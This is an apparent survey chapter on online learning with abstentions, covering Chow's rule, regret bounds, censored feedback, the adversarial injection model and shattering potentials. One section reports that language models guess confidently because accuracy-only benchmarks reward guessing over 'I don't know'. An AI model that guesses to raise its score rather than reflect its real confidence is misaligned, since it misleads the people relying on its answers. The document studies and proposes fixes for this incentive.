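The idea is older than online learning. In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (2017), Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues trace it to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on character-recognition programs that can reject a character instead of naming it.

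Suppose the mail filter knows that the more likely label of a message has probability p. Predicting that label costs 1 − p on average, because the prediction is wrong with that probability. Predicting the other label costs p, which is never less. Abstaining costs c. The filter should therefore abstain exactly when

1 − p > c,

that is, when its chance of error exceeds the price of an abstention. At c = 0.2, it answers if it is at least 80% sure and otherwise refers the message to the staff member.

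Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a misfiled message does 20 euros of damage and a manual check costs 1 euro, then c = 0.05 and the filter should answer only when its chance of error is 5% or less.

With two labels, the more likely one has a probability of at least 1/2, so a filter that predicts it errs with probability at most 1/2. The filter therefore gains nothing by abstaining when the price of an abstention is 1/2 or more.

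### A price instead of a budget

A price works well when the harms from mistakes and abstentions add up and someone can compare them, such as damage from misfiled mail and hours of staff time. The learner may then make many mistakes if the abstentions needed to avoid them would do more harm. A budget is more natural when nobody can say how many abstentions a mistake is worth, or when people will accept only a certain number of mistakes, as with a device that loses its licence after the third wrong diagnosis.

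On realizable sequences, a price can be used to choose a budget. An optimal learner with budget k has at most ELdim(H, k) nontrivial rounds, so its total loss is at most

k + c·(ELdim(H, k) − k).

For the million thresholds, this bound is lowest at k = 5 when c = 0.1. The learner then makes at most five mistakes and, if it makes all five, abstains at most 26 times, for a loss of 7.6. At c = 0.01, the best budget is three mistakes with up to 67 abstentions, for a loss of 3.67.

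Without realizability, the two models are less closely related. Cortes and colleagues note that the models come close only if the penalty for a mistake depends on the length of the sequence.

### Regret when the learner can abstain

Chow's rule needs the probability of each label, but an adversary that picks the labels supplies no such probability. The learner can still compare itself with a set of N fixed rules, which this branch of the theory calls experts. On each round it sees what every expert predicts before it answers. Its regret is

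R_T = (its expected total loss over T rounds) − (the number of mistakes of the best expert).

This definition applies even when the best expert makes mistakes. If the best of a million rules is wrong on 1,000 of a million messages, a learner with a regret of 35 has an expected loss of 1,035.

A learner that must always predict can't keep its regret below the order of √(T log N) in the worst case. The standard method guarantees √(T ln N / 2), which is about 2,630 for a million rules and a million messages. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, showed that the dependence on T disappears if the learner may abstain at any price below 1/2. Their bound is

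ln N / (2(1 − 2c)), or √(T ln N / 2) if that is smaller.

In the same example, it is about 35 at c = 0.4 and about 345 at c = 0.49. The learner gets full feedback, and the experts never abstain.

The algorithm gives every expert a weight of 1 and then treats each input as follows.

1. Add up the weights of the experts that predict + and of those that predict −. Let q be the smaller group's share of the total weight.
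2. Abstain with probability 2q. Otherwise, predict the label of the larger group.
3. See the true label and multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η).

The learning rate η controls how quickly an expert loses influence. Neu and Zhivotovskiy set it to the larger of 2(1 − 2c) and √(8 ln N / T). If the experts all agree, the learner always predicts. If experts holding 10% of the weight disagree with the rest, it abstains one time in five, and if the weight is evenly split, it always abstains.

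The coin flip in step 2 is necessary. Suppose the learner is deterministic, one expert always answers +, and another always answers −. The adversary contradicts every prediction and reveals + after every abstention. A learner that abstains on A of the T rounds loses cA + (T − A). Exactly one of the two experts is wrong each round, so the better one is wrong on at most T/2 rounds. It is also wrong on at most T − A rounds, because the expert that always answers + is right whenever the learner abstains. The regret is therefore at least cT/2, which is 200,000 for a million messages at c = 0.4.

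### Why the √T term disappears

The standard method copies one expert, which it draws at random in proportion to the weights. It thus predicts the minority's label with probability q. This amounts to following the majority with probability 1 − 2q and otherwise tossing a fair coin between the two labels. The new algorithm abstains in place of the coin toss. A toss costs 1/2 on average and an abstention costs c, so the learner saves

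2q·(1/2 − c) = (1 − 2c)·q

on every round, whichever label is true.

To see what this saving does to the regret, let r be the share of the weight that belongs to experts who turn out to be wrong. The round multiplies the total weight by 1 − r(1 − e^(−η)). Define the mix loss of the round as

f(r) = −(1/η)·ln(1 − r(1 − e^(−η))),

so that the total weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−η·f(r)). The total starts at N and never falls below the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−ηM) after M mistakes. The mix losses of all rounds therefore add up to at most M + (ln N)/η.

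A learner that copies a random expert has an expected loss of r, which exceeds the mix loss by up to η/8 per round, or ηT/8 over T rounds. Reducing η lowers this excess but raises (ln N)/η, and the smallest possible sum of the two is √(T ln N / 2).

The excess is close to (η/2)·r(1 − r), so it is largest when the experts are evenly split, as is the saving from abstentions. The saving covers the excess as long as η is not much above 2(1 − 2c)·q/(r(1 − r)). This threshold is at least 2(1 − 2c), because q is the smaller of r and 1 − r and so is never less than r(1 − r). The term that grew with T then disappears, leaving only (ln N)/η.

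This calculation is approximate, and the published proof doesn't account for the error. It relies on the inequality (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 1 + η/2, which is false for every positive η. Suppose that c = 0.4, so that η = 0.4, and that 20 experts take turns being the only one who is right in a round. In each cycle of 20 rounds, every expert makes 19 mistakes, but the algorithm loses about 19.014. After a million rounds its regret is about 700, whereas the stated bound is 7.5.

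Either of two small changes repairs the result. One is to set η = 1 − 2c, which makes the proof valid but doubles the bound to ln N / (1 − 2c), the form that Neu and Zhivotovskiy give in their introduction. *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* (2020), a follow-up in which the learning rate adapts to the data, uses the condition η ≤ 1 − 2c. The other is to keep η = 2(1 − 2c) but have the learner abstain slightly more often, with probability min(1, f(q)/c). The learner's expected loss is then at most the mix loss for either label, so the published bound holds. With 10% of the weight in the minority and c = 0.4, the probability of abstaining rises from 20% to 21%.

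The price of abstaining may also vary, for example because the staff are busier in the morning. Each round in which the price is too close to 1/2 for the chosen η then adds at most η/8 to the regret. With η = 0.2, a hundred such rounds add at most 2.5.

### Infinite classes and the price of one half

The bound for N experts extends to an infinite hypothesis class if its Littlestone dimension L is finite. Ben-David and colleagues had shown that a finite set of experts can imitate every hypothesis in such a class. Each expert runs Littlestone's optimal algorithm but reverses its prediction on a list of at most L rounds, fixed in advance. If a hypothesis in the class supplied the labels, the algorithm would make at most L mistakes, so the expert whose list contains just those rounds reproduces the hypothesis. There are at most (eT/L)^L such lists over T rounds.

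Putting this number in place of N gives the bound that Neu and Zhivotovskiy state for Littlestone dimension L:

L ln(eT/L) / (2(1 − 2c)), or √(L T ln(eT/L) / 2) if that is smaller.

For L = 5 and a million rounds, the values are as follows.

| Price of an abstention (c) | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 165 |
| 0.49 | about 1,651 |
| 0.5 | about 5,750 |

The √T-type bound takes over at a price of about 0.497. Below that, the regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

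At c = 1/2, an abstention adds as much to the learner's loss as a random guess does on average, so the saving is zero. Suppose that the labels are fair coin tosses and that one expert always answers + and the other always answers −. Every answer, including ⊥, then has an average loss of 1/2, so the learner loses 500,000 on average over a million rounds. The better expert, by luck, is wrong only about 499,600 times on average, which leaves a regret of about 400. This regret grows in proportion to √T. If c is 0.49 instead, a learner that always abstains loses 490,000 and easily beats both experts.

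Neu and Zhivotovskiy also prove that the bound for N experts has the right order for prices c from 1/4 to 1/2. No randomized learner can guarantee a regret of lower order than the smaller of log N / (1 − 2c) and √(T log N). Their proof represents the labels as −1/2 and +1/2 and an abstention as 0, and defines the loss as the distance between answer and label raised to the power log₂(1/c). A mistake then has loss 1 and an abstention has loss c. The loss is the squared distance at c = 1/4 and approaches the absolute distance as c approaches 1/2. A curved loss allows low regret because an answer halfway between the labels has a smaller loss than the average loss of the two extreme answers, but this advantage shrinks to zero as the loss becomes linear.

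### Experts that abstain, and labels that stay hidden

Cortes and colleagues had studied a harder version of the problem. Each of their experts consists of a predictor and a rule for when to abstain, and the learner chooses one expert to follow on each round. If that expert abstains, the learner incurs a loss of c and never sees the label (censored feedback). One of their examples is a voice assistant that asks the user to rephrase a question and so gets no feedback on the answer it would have given.

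When the learner predicts, the label tells it how every expert would have done. When it abstains, it knows only the losses of the other abstaining experts, which are all c. Against an adversary, it can compensate by dividing each observed loss of a predicting expert by the probability that it would have seen that loss. Losses that it rarely sees thus count for more when they do appear. With N experts, this method has a regret of at most

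√(2(c² + 1)·T·ln N).

For 2,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.2, this is about 398. The √T remains, and Neu and Zhivotovskiy leave open whether a better method could remove it. In their own model only the learner can abstain, while here the best expert may abstain too.

Cortes and colleagues mostly study inputs and labels drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A natural strategy is to record each expert's average loss and follow the one that looks best, but hidden labels can bias the averages. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, equally often in each half, and c = 0.3. Two experts perform as follows.

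| Expert | Loss below 1/2 | Loss above 1/2 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.10 | 0.30 (always abstains) | 0.20 |
| Bold | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

If the first inputs all fall below 1/2, the cautious expert looks better and the learner follows it. From then on, the learner abstains on every input above 1/2 and never sees a label there. It still records the bold expert's errors below 1/2, so that expert's average loss stays near 0.25, twice its true value. The cautious expert's average loss settles at 0.20, so the learner never switches. The learner loses an extra 0.075 per round, or 750 over 10,000 rounds.

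Bandit algorithms, which learn from the results of their own choices, usually guard against such errors by subtracting a margin from each expert's average loss. The margin shrinks as observations of that expert accumulate, so rarely observed experts are favored. Cortes and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, the regret still grows in proportion to T with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

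A safe correction is to update an expert only when the learner would have observed its loss whatever the input. If expert B abstains wherever expert A does, following A always reveals B's loss, because the learner either sees the label or knows that both abstain, so these observations of B's loss are unbiased. But few pairs of experts satisfy this condition.

Their main algorithm, UCB-GT, relaxes it. It estimates from past inputs how often A abstains while B predicts. If this is rare enough, following A also updates B, and on the few rounds where the label stays hidden, the learner records a loss of 0 for B. This makes B look slightly too good, so the learner is more likely to try it and see its real losses. The limit on how often this can happen tightens over time, which keeps the bias smaller than the margin. For a fixed set of experts, the regret then grows only with log T.

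Cortes and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten datasets: eight from a public repository, one of horse and boat images, and one artificial. They combined 100 random linear predictors with 20 abstention rules into 2,000 experts, and ran 10,000 rounds at penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per abstention. They averaged the regret over five random draws of the data for each of five sets of experts.

UCB-GT had lower regret than the safe method and a standard bandit algorithm on every dataset and at every price. On most datasets it came close to an idealised learner that sees every label. UCB-GT probably did better because it shares each observation among more experts. Of the 4 million ordered pairs of experts, it used between 1 and 3 million, compared with about 200,000 for the safe method. The standard algorithm updates only the expert it follows, so with 2,000 experts it collects an average of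 five observations per expert. As Chow's rule would suggest, the chosen experts abstained less often as the price rose. Because the predictors were random and not trained, the experiments measure how quickly a learner finds the best expert in a given set, not how accurate that expert is.

### Scoring the answers of language models

The same comparison applies to tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests encourage models to guess. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess can only help. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

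They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for t = 0.9.

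This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t. A wrong answer scores 1/(1 − t) points less than a right one, and an abstention scores 1 point less, so the penalty for an abstention is 1 − t times the penalty for a mistake. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to t = 0 and c = 1. For a language model, unlike a filter with two labels, abstaining can be better than guessing even when c is above 1/2, because the model's best guess can be very unlikely to be right. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 attempts.

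SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, records abstentions separately. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and about 3% of the questions have defects such as faulty reference answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last three columns below show those results with the penalties applied, in points per 100 questions.

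| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many mistakes. On Chow's scale, gpt-5-thinking-mini has the lower total loss whenever an abstention counts for less than about 0.96 of a mistake. But if the penalty was 1, even gpt-5-thinking-mini should have abstained more often. It was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so always saying "I don't know" would have scored better.

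However, neither model had been told of a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its threshold as a student does in an exam. Without a stated threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends on the scoring rule. If the threshold t is stated, the same model can do well under all the rules by answering only when its confidence exceeds t.

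Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts offered partial credit for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but all four still had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were therefore right when the threshold was 75%, and fewer than 90% when it was 90%.

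In a simple check, the model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. When the prompt didn't mention a penalty, this check reduced both wrong answers and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. For a penalty of zero, where abstaining is pointless, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The experiment used each model's default settings, so it doesn't rank the four models fairly.

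## Random inputs mixed with adversarial ones: known distribution (2023–2026)

Neither limiting mistakes nor penalizing abstentions helps when an adversary picks every input and the class is too rich. On thresholds over the real line, the bisection attack makes the learner err or abstain on every round, however long the sequence is. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) recall in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* that if an adversary can force mistakes in proportion to the number of rounds, the class contains threshold problems of unlimited size.

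Random inputs are far easier to handle than adversarial ones, but a guarantee for purely random inputs no longer holds once an attacker can add to them. Most real sequences mix the two. For example, most messages to a mail filter come from people who know nothing about it, but some come from spammers who have studied it closely. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed a model in which an adversary adds inputs of its choice to a random stream.

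### The injection model

Before the first round, the adversary fixes the true rule and a probability distribution over inputs, called the clean distribution. Each round has three steps.

1. The adversary decides whether to inject. If it does, it picks any input it likes. If not, the input is a fresh random draw from the clean distribution.
2. The learner answers +, − or ⊥ without being told whether the round is clean or injected.
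3. The learner sees the true label.

The adversary may inject inputs on any number of rounds, even all of them. It may also be adaptive, meaning it can react to the learner's earlier answers and to earlier clean inputs. But it must decide whether to inject before it sees the current random draw. Otherwise it could let through only the draws that cause trouble, and the clean inputs would no longer be random.

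Labels stay correct on injected rounds. A spammer can send the filter a bizarre message, but the staff member still classifies it correctly, so the sequence is realizable.

In the injection model, a mistake counts on every round, but an abstention counts only on a clean round. Both earlier models count every abstention. Suppose an attacker injects 400,000 of a million messages, and the filter abstains on all of these and on two clean ones. In the budget model, the filter has abstained 400,002 times. If each abstention adds 0.1 to the loss, as in the other earlier model, its loss is about 40,000. In the injection model, only the two abstentions on clean messages count. The learner cannot compute this number because it never finds out which rounds were clean.

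In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) call the free abstentions "essentially necessary". If abstentions on injected inputs counted, the bisection attack would again force a mistake or a counted abstention on every round.

Free abstentions don't suit every application. The member of staff still has to read the 400,000 injected messages, which takes more than 6,600 hours at one minute each. Free abstentions better suit a processor that guesses which way a program will branch, the example Blanchard and colleagues use. Compared with waiting for the branch condition, this speculative execution saves time if the guess is right and wastes work if it is wrong. Waiting on an ordinary program gives up the saving, so it counts against the processor. Waiting on an input that an attacker designed to mislead the processor only makes it as slow as one that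 never guesses, so it doesn't need to be counted.

### When abstaining on every disagreement works

For thresholds, the learner can still abstain on every disagreement, as it did with purely random inputs. An injected input can only narrow the interval in which the true threshold may lie, because its label is correct. The learner therefore still makes no mistakes and abstains on the nth clean input with probability at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most about 28, no matter how many inputs the adversary injects.

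The same strategy fails on intervals, where a single unbroken stretch of the line has the label +. If the true interval is so small that clean inputs never hit it, the learner sees only the label − and abstains on every new clean input.

Goel and colleagues suggest looking at the nearest earlier inputs on either side of the new one. If both have the same label, the learner predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains. With a single interval, it makes at most one mistake, since a wrong prediction reveals where the interval is or where it ends. It abstains on a clean input only if that input is the leftmost or rightmost so far, or the closest so far to one end of the interval among inputs on the same side of that end. At most six of the first n clean inputs qualify, so the learner abstains on the nth with probability at most 6/n, and the expected number of these abstentions over a million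 rounds is at most about 78.

This learner accepts a small risk of a mistake because it would learn a lot from being wrong. To do the same for any class, a learner needs a general measure of how much it would learn from a label.

### Why not test a finite set of rules?

From here on, the learner knows the clean distribution. An obvious way to use this knowledge is to run majority vote over a finite set of rules that approximates the infinite class well on clean inputs. For a class of VC dimension d, about T^d rules are enough for T rounds, up to a constant in the exponent, so majority vote would make on the order of d log T mistakes and never abstain.

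The approximation is good only on clean inputs. If the finite set consists of a million evenly spaced thresholds and the true one lies between two neighbours, the adversary can inject one input just below the true threshold and one just above it, both inside the gap. Their true labels are + and −, but every rule in the finite set gives both the same label. This eliminates every rule, so the guarantee of majority vote no longer applies.

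Knowing the distribution doesn't let the learner recognise injected inputs either, because an attacker can send a perfectly ordinary message.

### Shattering probabilities

Goel and colleagues use the distribution to measure how much uncertainty remains in the version space V. The shattering probability ρ_j(V) is the probability that V shatters j independent draws from the clean distribution, meaning that the hypotheses in V label them in all 2^j possible ways. For example, ρ₁(V) is the probability that hypotheses in V assign different labels to a clean input. For j > d, ρ_j(V) = 0, and by convention ρ₀(V) = 1 when V is nonempty.

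Intervals show why values of j above 1 matter, because the learner can make progress while ρ₁ stays the same. Suppose that clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the learner has seen the label − at 999 evenly spaced points, which leave 1,000 gaps. Any new input could still be +, so ρ₁ remains 1. But V shatters two draws only if both fall into the same gap, so ρ₂ has dropped from 1 to 0.001.

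A new input x splits V into V[x, +] and V[x, −], the hypotheses that give x each label. Take j clean draws and ask which of the two parts shatters them. If either does, so does V. If both do, V shatters the draws together with x, because every labelling of the draws is available with either label for x. Averaging over the draws gives

ρ_j(V[x, +]) + ρ_j(V[x, −]) ≤ ρ_j(V) + P(V shatters x and j clean draws).

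If x is a clean draw, the last term averages ρ_(j+1)(V), the probability that V shatters j+1 clean draws. When that is much smaller than ρ_j(V), a clean input will rarely leave both parts with a ρ_j close to ρ_j(V). The 2023 and 2026 analyses both rely on this inequality.

### One level at a time

Goel and colleagues' learner uses one shattering probability at a time. It starts at level j = d and handles each input as follows.

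1. Compute ρ_j for V[x, +] and V[x, −].
2. If both values are at least 0.6·ρ_j(V), abstain. Otherwise, predict the label whose part has the larger value.
3. See the true label and delete the hypotheses that contradict it.
4. While ρ_j(V) is at most T^(−j), lower j by one.

At level 0, the learner abstains on every disagreement. (The published listing lowers j at most once per round, but repeating the test makes the analysis simpler.)

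If the next input in the interval example falls in the middle of a gap, the label − would leave ρ₂ at 0.0009995, while + would reduce it to 0.0000005. The second value is far below 60% of 0.001, so the learner predicts −, although members of V disagree about every input between the 999 points.

Each mistake leaves the part with the smaller value, so it multiplies ρ_j by less than 0.6. The learner stays at level j only while ρ_j is above T^(−j), which allows about j·log T / log(5/3) mistakes there. Summing over levels 1 to d gives a total proportional to (1 + 2 + … + d)·log T, which is O(d² log T). The count restarts at each level because the next shattering probability may still be close to 1 when the learner moves down, regardless of earlier mistakes.

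For the abstentions, suppose that the learner is at level j. It has already left level j + 1, so ρ_(j+1) is at most T^(−(j+1)), while ρ_j is still above T^(−j). Their ratio is below 1/T. If the learner abstains, the two parts add up to at least 1.2·ρ_j(V), so the last term in the inequality above must be at least 0.2·ρ_j(V). By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, a clean input does this with a probability of at most

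ρ_(j+1)(V) / (0.2·ρ_j(V)) ≤ 5/T.

Goel and colleagues bound the expected number of clean abstentions by 6d because they allow T rounds for each level. But the levels share the same T rounds, so with repeated testing in step 4 the expected total is at most 5 for every d.

They conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow in proportion to d instead of d², and suggested choosing the level again on each round.

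### All levels in one potential

Blanchard and colleagues proved the conjecture by combining the levels. Their weighted shattering potential is

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V),

where β is a positive number that the learner chooses in advance. The rule resembles the earlier one, with three quarters in place of 0.6.

1. Compute Θ(V[x, +]) and Θ(V[x, −]).
2. If both exceed ¾·Θ(V), abstain. Otherwise, predict the label whose part has the larger potential.
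3. After a mistake, delete the hypotheses that contradict the true label. After any other round, leave V as it is.

**Mistakes.** Each ρ_j is at most 1, so the potential starts at no more than 1 + β + … + β^d, which is at most (1 + β)^d. It never falls below 1, because the true rule stays in V and keeps ρ₀ at 1. A mistake leaves the part with the smaller potential, which is at most three quarters of Θ(V). After M mistakes, therefore, 1 ≤ (3/4)^M·(1 + β)^d, and so

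M ≤ d·log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

This limit holds on every run, whatever the adversary does.

**Clean abstentions.** Multiply the inequality for the two parts by β^j and add up all levels. The potentials of the two parts then sum to at most Θ(V) + E(x), where E(x) is the sum of β^j·P(V shatters x and j clean draws) over j from 0 to d − 1. If the learner abstains, the two potentials sum to more than 1.5·Θ(V), so E(x) must exceed Θ(V)/2. For a clean input, the average of E(x) is

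ρ₁(V) + β·ρ₂(V) + … + β^(d−1)·ρ_d(V).

These are the terms of the potential except the first, divided by β. The average is therefore at most Θ(V)/β, and by Markov's inequality E(x) exceeds Θ(V)/2 with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is at most 2T/β.

The weights β^j make a single count possible. Adding one clean input to a shattered set moves it up a level, where it has β times the weight, so the potential already includes everything that could cause an abstention.

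Thresholds with uniform clean inputs are a simple example of the rule. Let w be the probability that a clean input falls in the interval where the threshold may still lie. The potential is 1 + βw, and an input that splits the interval gives two potentials that sum to 2 + βw. The learner abstains only if both exceed three quarters of 1 + βw, which requires βw < 1, so it keeps predicting until w falls below 1/β. At β = 1,000,000, the bisection attack causes 20 mistakes before the learner abstains at the midpoint. Inputs away from the midpoint can force two more, but no attack can force more than 22 in total. The general bound for this case is 48.

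### Choosing β

For a class of VC dimension 3 and a million rounds, the bounds are as follows.

| β | Mistakes, at most | Expected clean abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 144 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 200 |
| 100 | 48 | 20,000 |

Dividing β by 100 lowers the limit on mistakes by 48 and multiplies the bound on clean abstentions by 100. In general, allowing d more mistakes reduces the bound on clean abstentions by about a quarter. This tradeoff doesn't level off as it did for finite classes in the budget model, so a learner can make clean abstentions arbitrarily rare. At β = 10,000,000, the limit is 168 mistakes and the expected number of clean abstentions is at most 0.2, so the chance of having none is at least 80%.

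For a fixed β, the mistake bound stays the same regardless of the number of rounds T, while the learner's clean abstentions may grow in proportion to T.

The advantage over the level-based learner increases with d. Counting the mistakes at each level separately shows that, again over a million rounds, that learner makes at most 165 mistakes for d = 3 and 1,495 for d = 10. The weighted potential with β = T gives bounds of 144 and 480.

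Both bounds hold under censored feedback, where the learner does not see the labels of inputs on which it abstained. The weighted learner updates V only after mistakes, so it never uses those labels, and Goel and colleagues point out that their guarantee still holds if the learner ignores them.

This approach isn't always the best one, even when the VC dimension is low. Monotone disjunctions of 100 words have VC dimension 100, so the bound at β = 1,000,000 is 4,802 mistakes, whereas the simple list-keeping learner makes at most 100 and never abstains. The injection model helps when the Littlestone dimension is infinite or much larger than the VC dimension. Linear separators in ten dimensions have VC dimension 10 if the boundary passes through the origin, and the bound of 480 mistakes holds without any margin. But with a margin as small as 10^(−13), the learner that always follows the larger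 volume has a slightly lower bound, about 450.

### What the learner has to compute and know

Blanchard and colleagues state that computing the potential typically takes time exponential in d. For example, checking directly whether V shatters 20 points requires finding a suitable hypothesis for each of about a million labellings, and the potential averages over all possible sets of 20 clean inputs. Goel and colleagues asked whether a polynomial-time learner exists for linear separators, even if the clean inputs follow a normal distribution. The 2026 paper still lists efficient algorithms for this model as an open problem.

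The learner also needs very precise knowledge of the clean distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, observe that the 2023 result assumes exact answers to any question about the distribution, and that estimating those answers naively would take T^O(d) samples. With d = 3 and T = 1,000,000, the level-based learner must detect when ρ₃ falls to 10^(−18). A computer testing a billion random triples per second would take about 30 years, on average, to find a shattered one. The weighted potential at β = T is just as sensitive, since ρ₃ = 10^(−18) contributes as much to it as ρ₀. At β = 100, the corresponding value of ρ₃ is 10^(−6), so accepting more clean abstentions also makes the distribution easier to estimate.

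A bank of past clean inputs, which need no labels, can sometimes replace the known distribution. As part of a method for adaptive adversaries, Blanchard and colleagues divide the bank into blocks of N inputs and replace ρ_j with the share of j-element subsets that V shatters. For classes with some extra structure, such as linear separators, the probability of abstaining on a later clean input is of order d/N, so abstaining on only a handful of clean inputs in a million rounds requires blocks of millions of inputs. For the mail filter, someone would have to collect several such blocks of ordinary messages and make sure none came from an attacker.

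## Random inputs mixed with adversarial ones: unknown distribution (2023–2026)

In this harder version of the injection model, the learner knows neither the clean distribution nor which past rounds were clean. In practice, a mail filter has only the messages that have arrived so far, with no sure way to tell which came from honest senders, and an attacker may have sent most of them. As before, labels are correct, every mistake counts, and an abstention counts only on a clean round.

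Whether the adversary is adaptive or oblivious now matters a great deal. An oblivious adversary decides in advance when to inject inputs and which inputs to inject. Feedback is full unless stated otherwise.

### Why observed frequencies mislead

A natural way to estimate a shattering probability is to use a frequency in the past examples. Goel and colleagues describe such an estimate of ρ_j. For each set of j past examples, it tests whether the hypotheses that fit the labels of all the other past examples can still label those j in every possible way. The estimate is the share of sets that pass. It would be right on average if every past input were a random draw.

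Blanchard and colleagues point out that an adversary can ruin the estimate of ρ₁ with duplicates. Suppose H consists of intervals on the line, and the learner has seen 100 different clean inputs, all labeled −. If the learner leaves out any one of them, a tiny interval could still cover that input, so the estimate is 100/100 = 1. This is correct, because a fresh clean input could still have either label.

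Now the adversary injects 9,900 copies of one of these inputs. The copies add no information, so the true ρ₁ is still 1. But when one copy is left out, the others still determine its label, so it fails the test. Only the 99 other inputs in the history of 10,000 pass, and the estimate drops to 0.0099. With more copies, the adversary can push the estimate arbitrarily close to zero, and a learner that relied on it would conclude that it had almost nothing left to learn.

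The copies only reduce the number of inputs that pass from 100 to 99. The problem comes from dividing by the length of the history, so one solution is to count without dividing.

### Mistakes that settle many earlier inputs

Goel and colleagues did this for two kinds of class, one of which is axis-aligned rectangles. Suppose the filter measures the length of each message and the number of links in it, and a message is junk if both numbers lie within certain ranges. The learner answers − until the first + appears. From then on, it keeps the smallest rectangle that contains all the + inputs so far. When the label of a new input is uncertain, the learner counts the earlier inputs that lie between this rectangle and the new input in at least one coordinate. It answers − if there are at least s of them and abstains otherwise.

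Each time the learner wrongly answers −, the rectangle has to stretch past at least s earlier coordinates. The T inputs have 2T coordinates in all, and the rectangle passes each one only once, so the learner makes at most 2T/s mistakes of this kind, plus one on the first input labelled +.

To bound the abstentions, we define a clean input as attackable if some choice of injected inputs would make the learner abstain on it. Among n clean inputs, at most 4s + 4 are attackable: the + input furthest out in each of the four directions, and the s nearest − inputs on each of the four sides of the true rectangle. Each of the n inputs is equally likely to have come last, so the learner abstains on the nth clean input with probability at most (4s + 4)/n. With s = 250 and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 8,001 mistakes and abstains on at most about 14,450 clean inputs in expectation. These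 bounds also hold against adaptive adversaries, because the definition of attackable already allows for every possible injection.

With p coordinates instead of two, the best choice of s gives errors of order p·√(T log T). (The published theorem has √p in place of p, because its proof counts only 2s attackable − inputs in total, although each of the 2p sides can contribute s. The paper's introduction has the correct rate.)

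The other kind of class is any class of VC dimension 1. A structure theorem shows that every such class can be drawn as a tree. After the learner flips some labels according to a fixed reference rule, every hypothesis assigns + to the inputs on a path from the root down to some point, and − to all others. Thresholds form a tree with a single branch. The learner again answers − only if a mistake would determine the labels of many earlier inputs, and both errors are of order √(T log T).

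Edelman and Goel turned this principle into a general method. Their learner gives every group of k past examples a score for how uncertain the group remains once the labels outside it are known, then adds up the scores. If one label for the new input would lower the total by at least s, the learner predicts the other label. Otherwise it abstains. Each mistake lowers the total by at least s, and no round can raise it by more than a constant times T^(k−1), so over T rounds the number of mistakes is at most of order T^k/s.

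The number of abstentions depends on what Edelman and Goel call robust witnesses. A witness for an input x is a group of k examples whose score would drop by at least 1 if x had the wrong label. The witness is robust if this holds no matter which correctly labelled inputs the adversary adds. If every set of m examples contains an input with a robust witness, then a large set of clean inputs contains one with so many witnesses that giving it the wrong label would lower the total score by more than s. The learner never abstains on such an input, so only a limited number of clean inputs are attackable. With the best choice of s, both errors are of order T^(k/(k+1)), up to logarithmic factors.

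Rectangles and classes of VC dimension 1 need only k = 1, which gives √T again. The new case was half-planes, where a straight line separates the + inputs from the − inputs and k = 2. Either the first point of a pair lies deeper on the + side, or the second does, or neither does, and the pair's score is the number of these answers still possible. Suppose A and B are both + and B lies deeper. Every point beyond B on the line from A through B lies deeper still, so it must also be +. If such a point had the label −, B could not be the deeper one, and the pair would lose a possible answer. The bound is of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

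### A tree that hides the clean rounds

A learner that knows the distribution makes at most 48 mistakes over a million rounds for a class of VC dimension 1, and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average. When the distribution is unknown, the methods above have upper bounds in the thousands for both mistakes and abstentions. Edelman and Goel proved that part of this gap is unavoidable.

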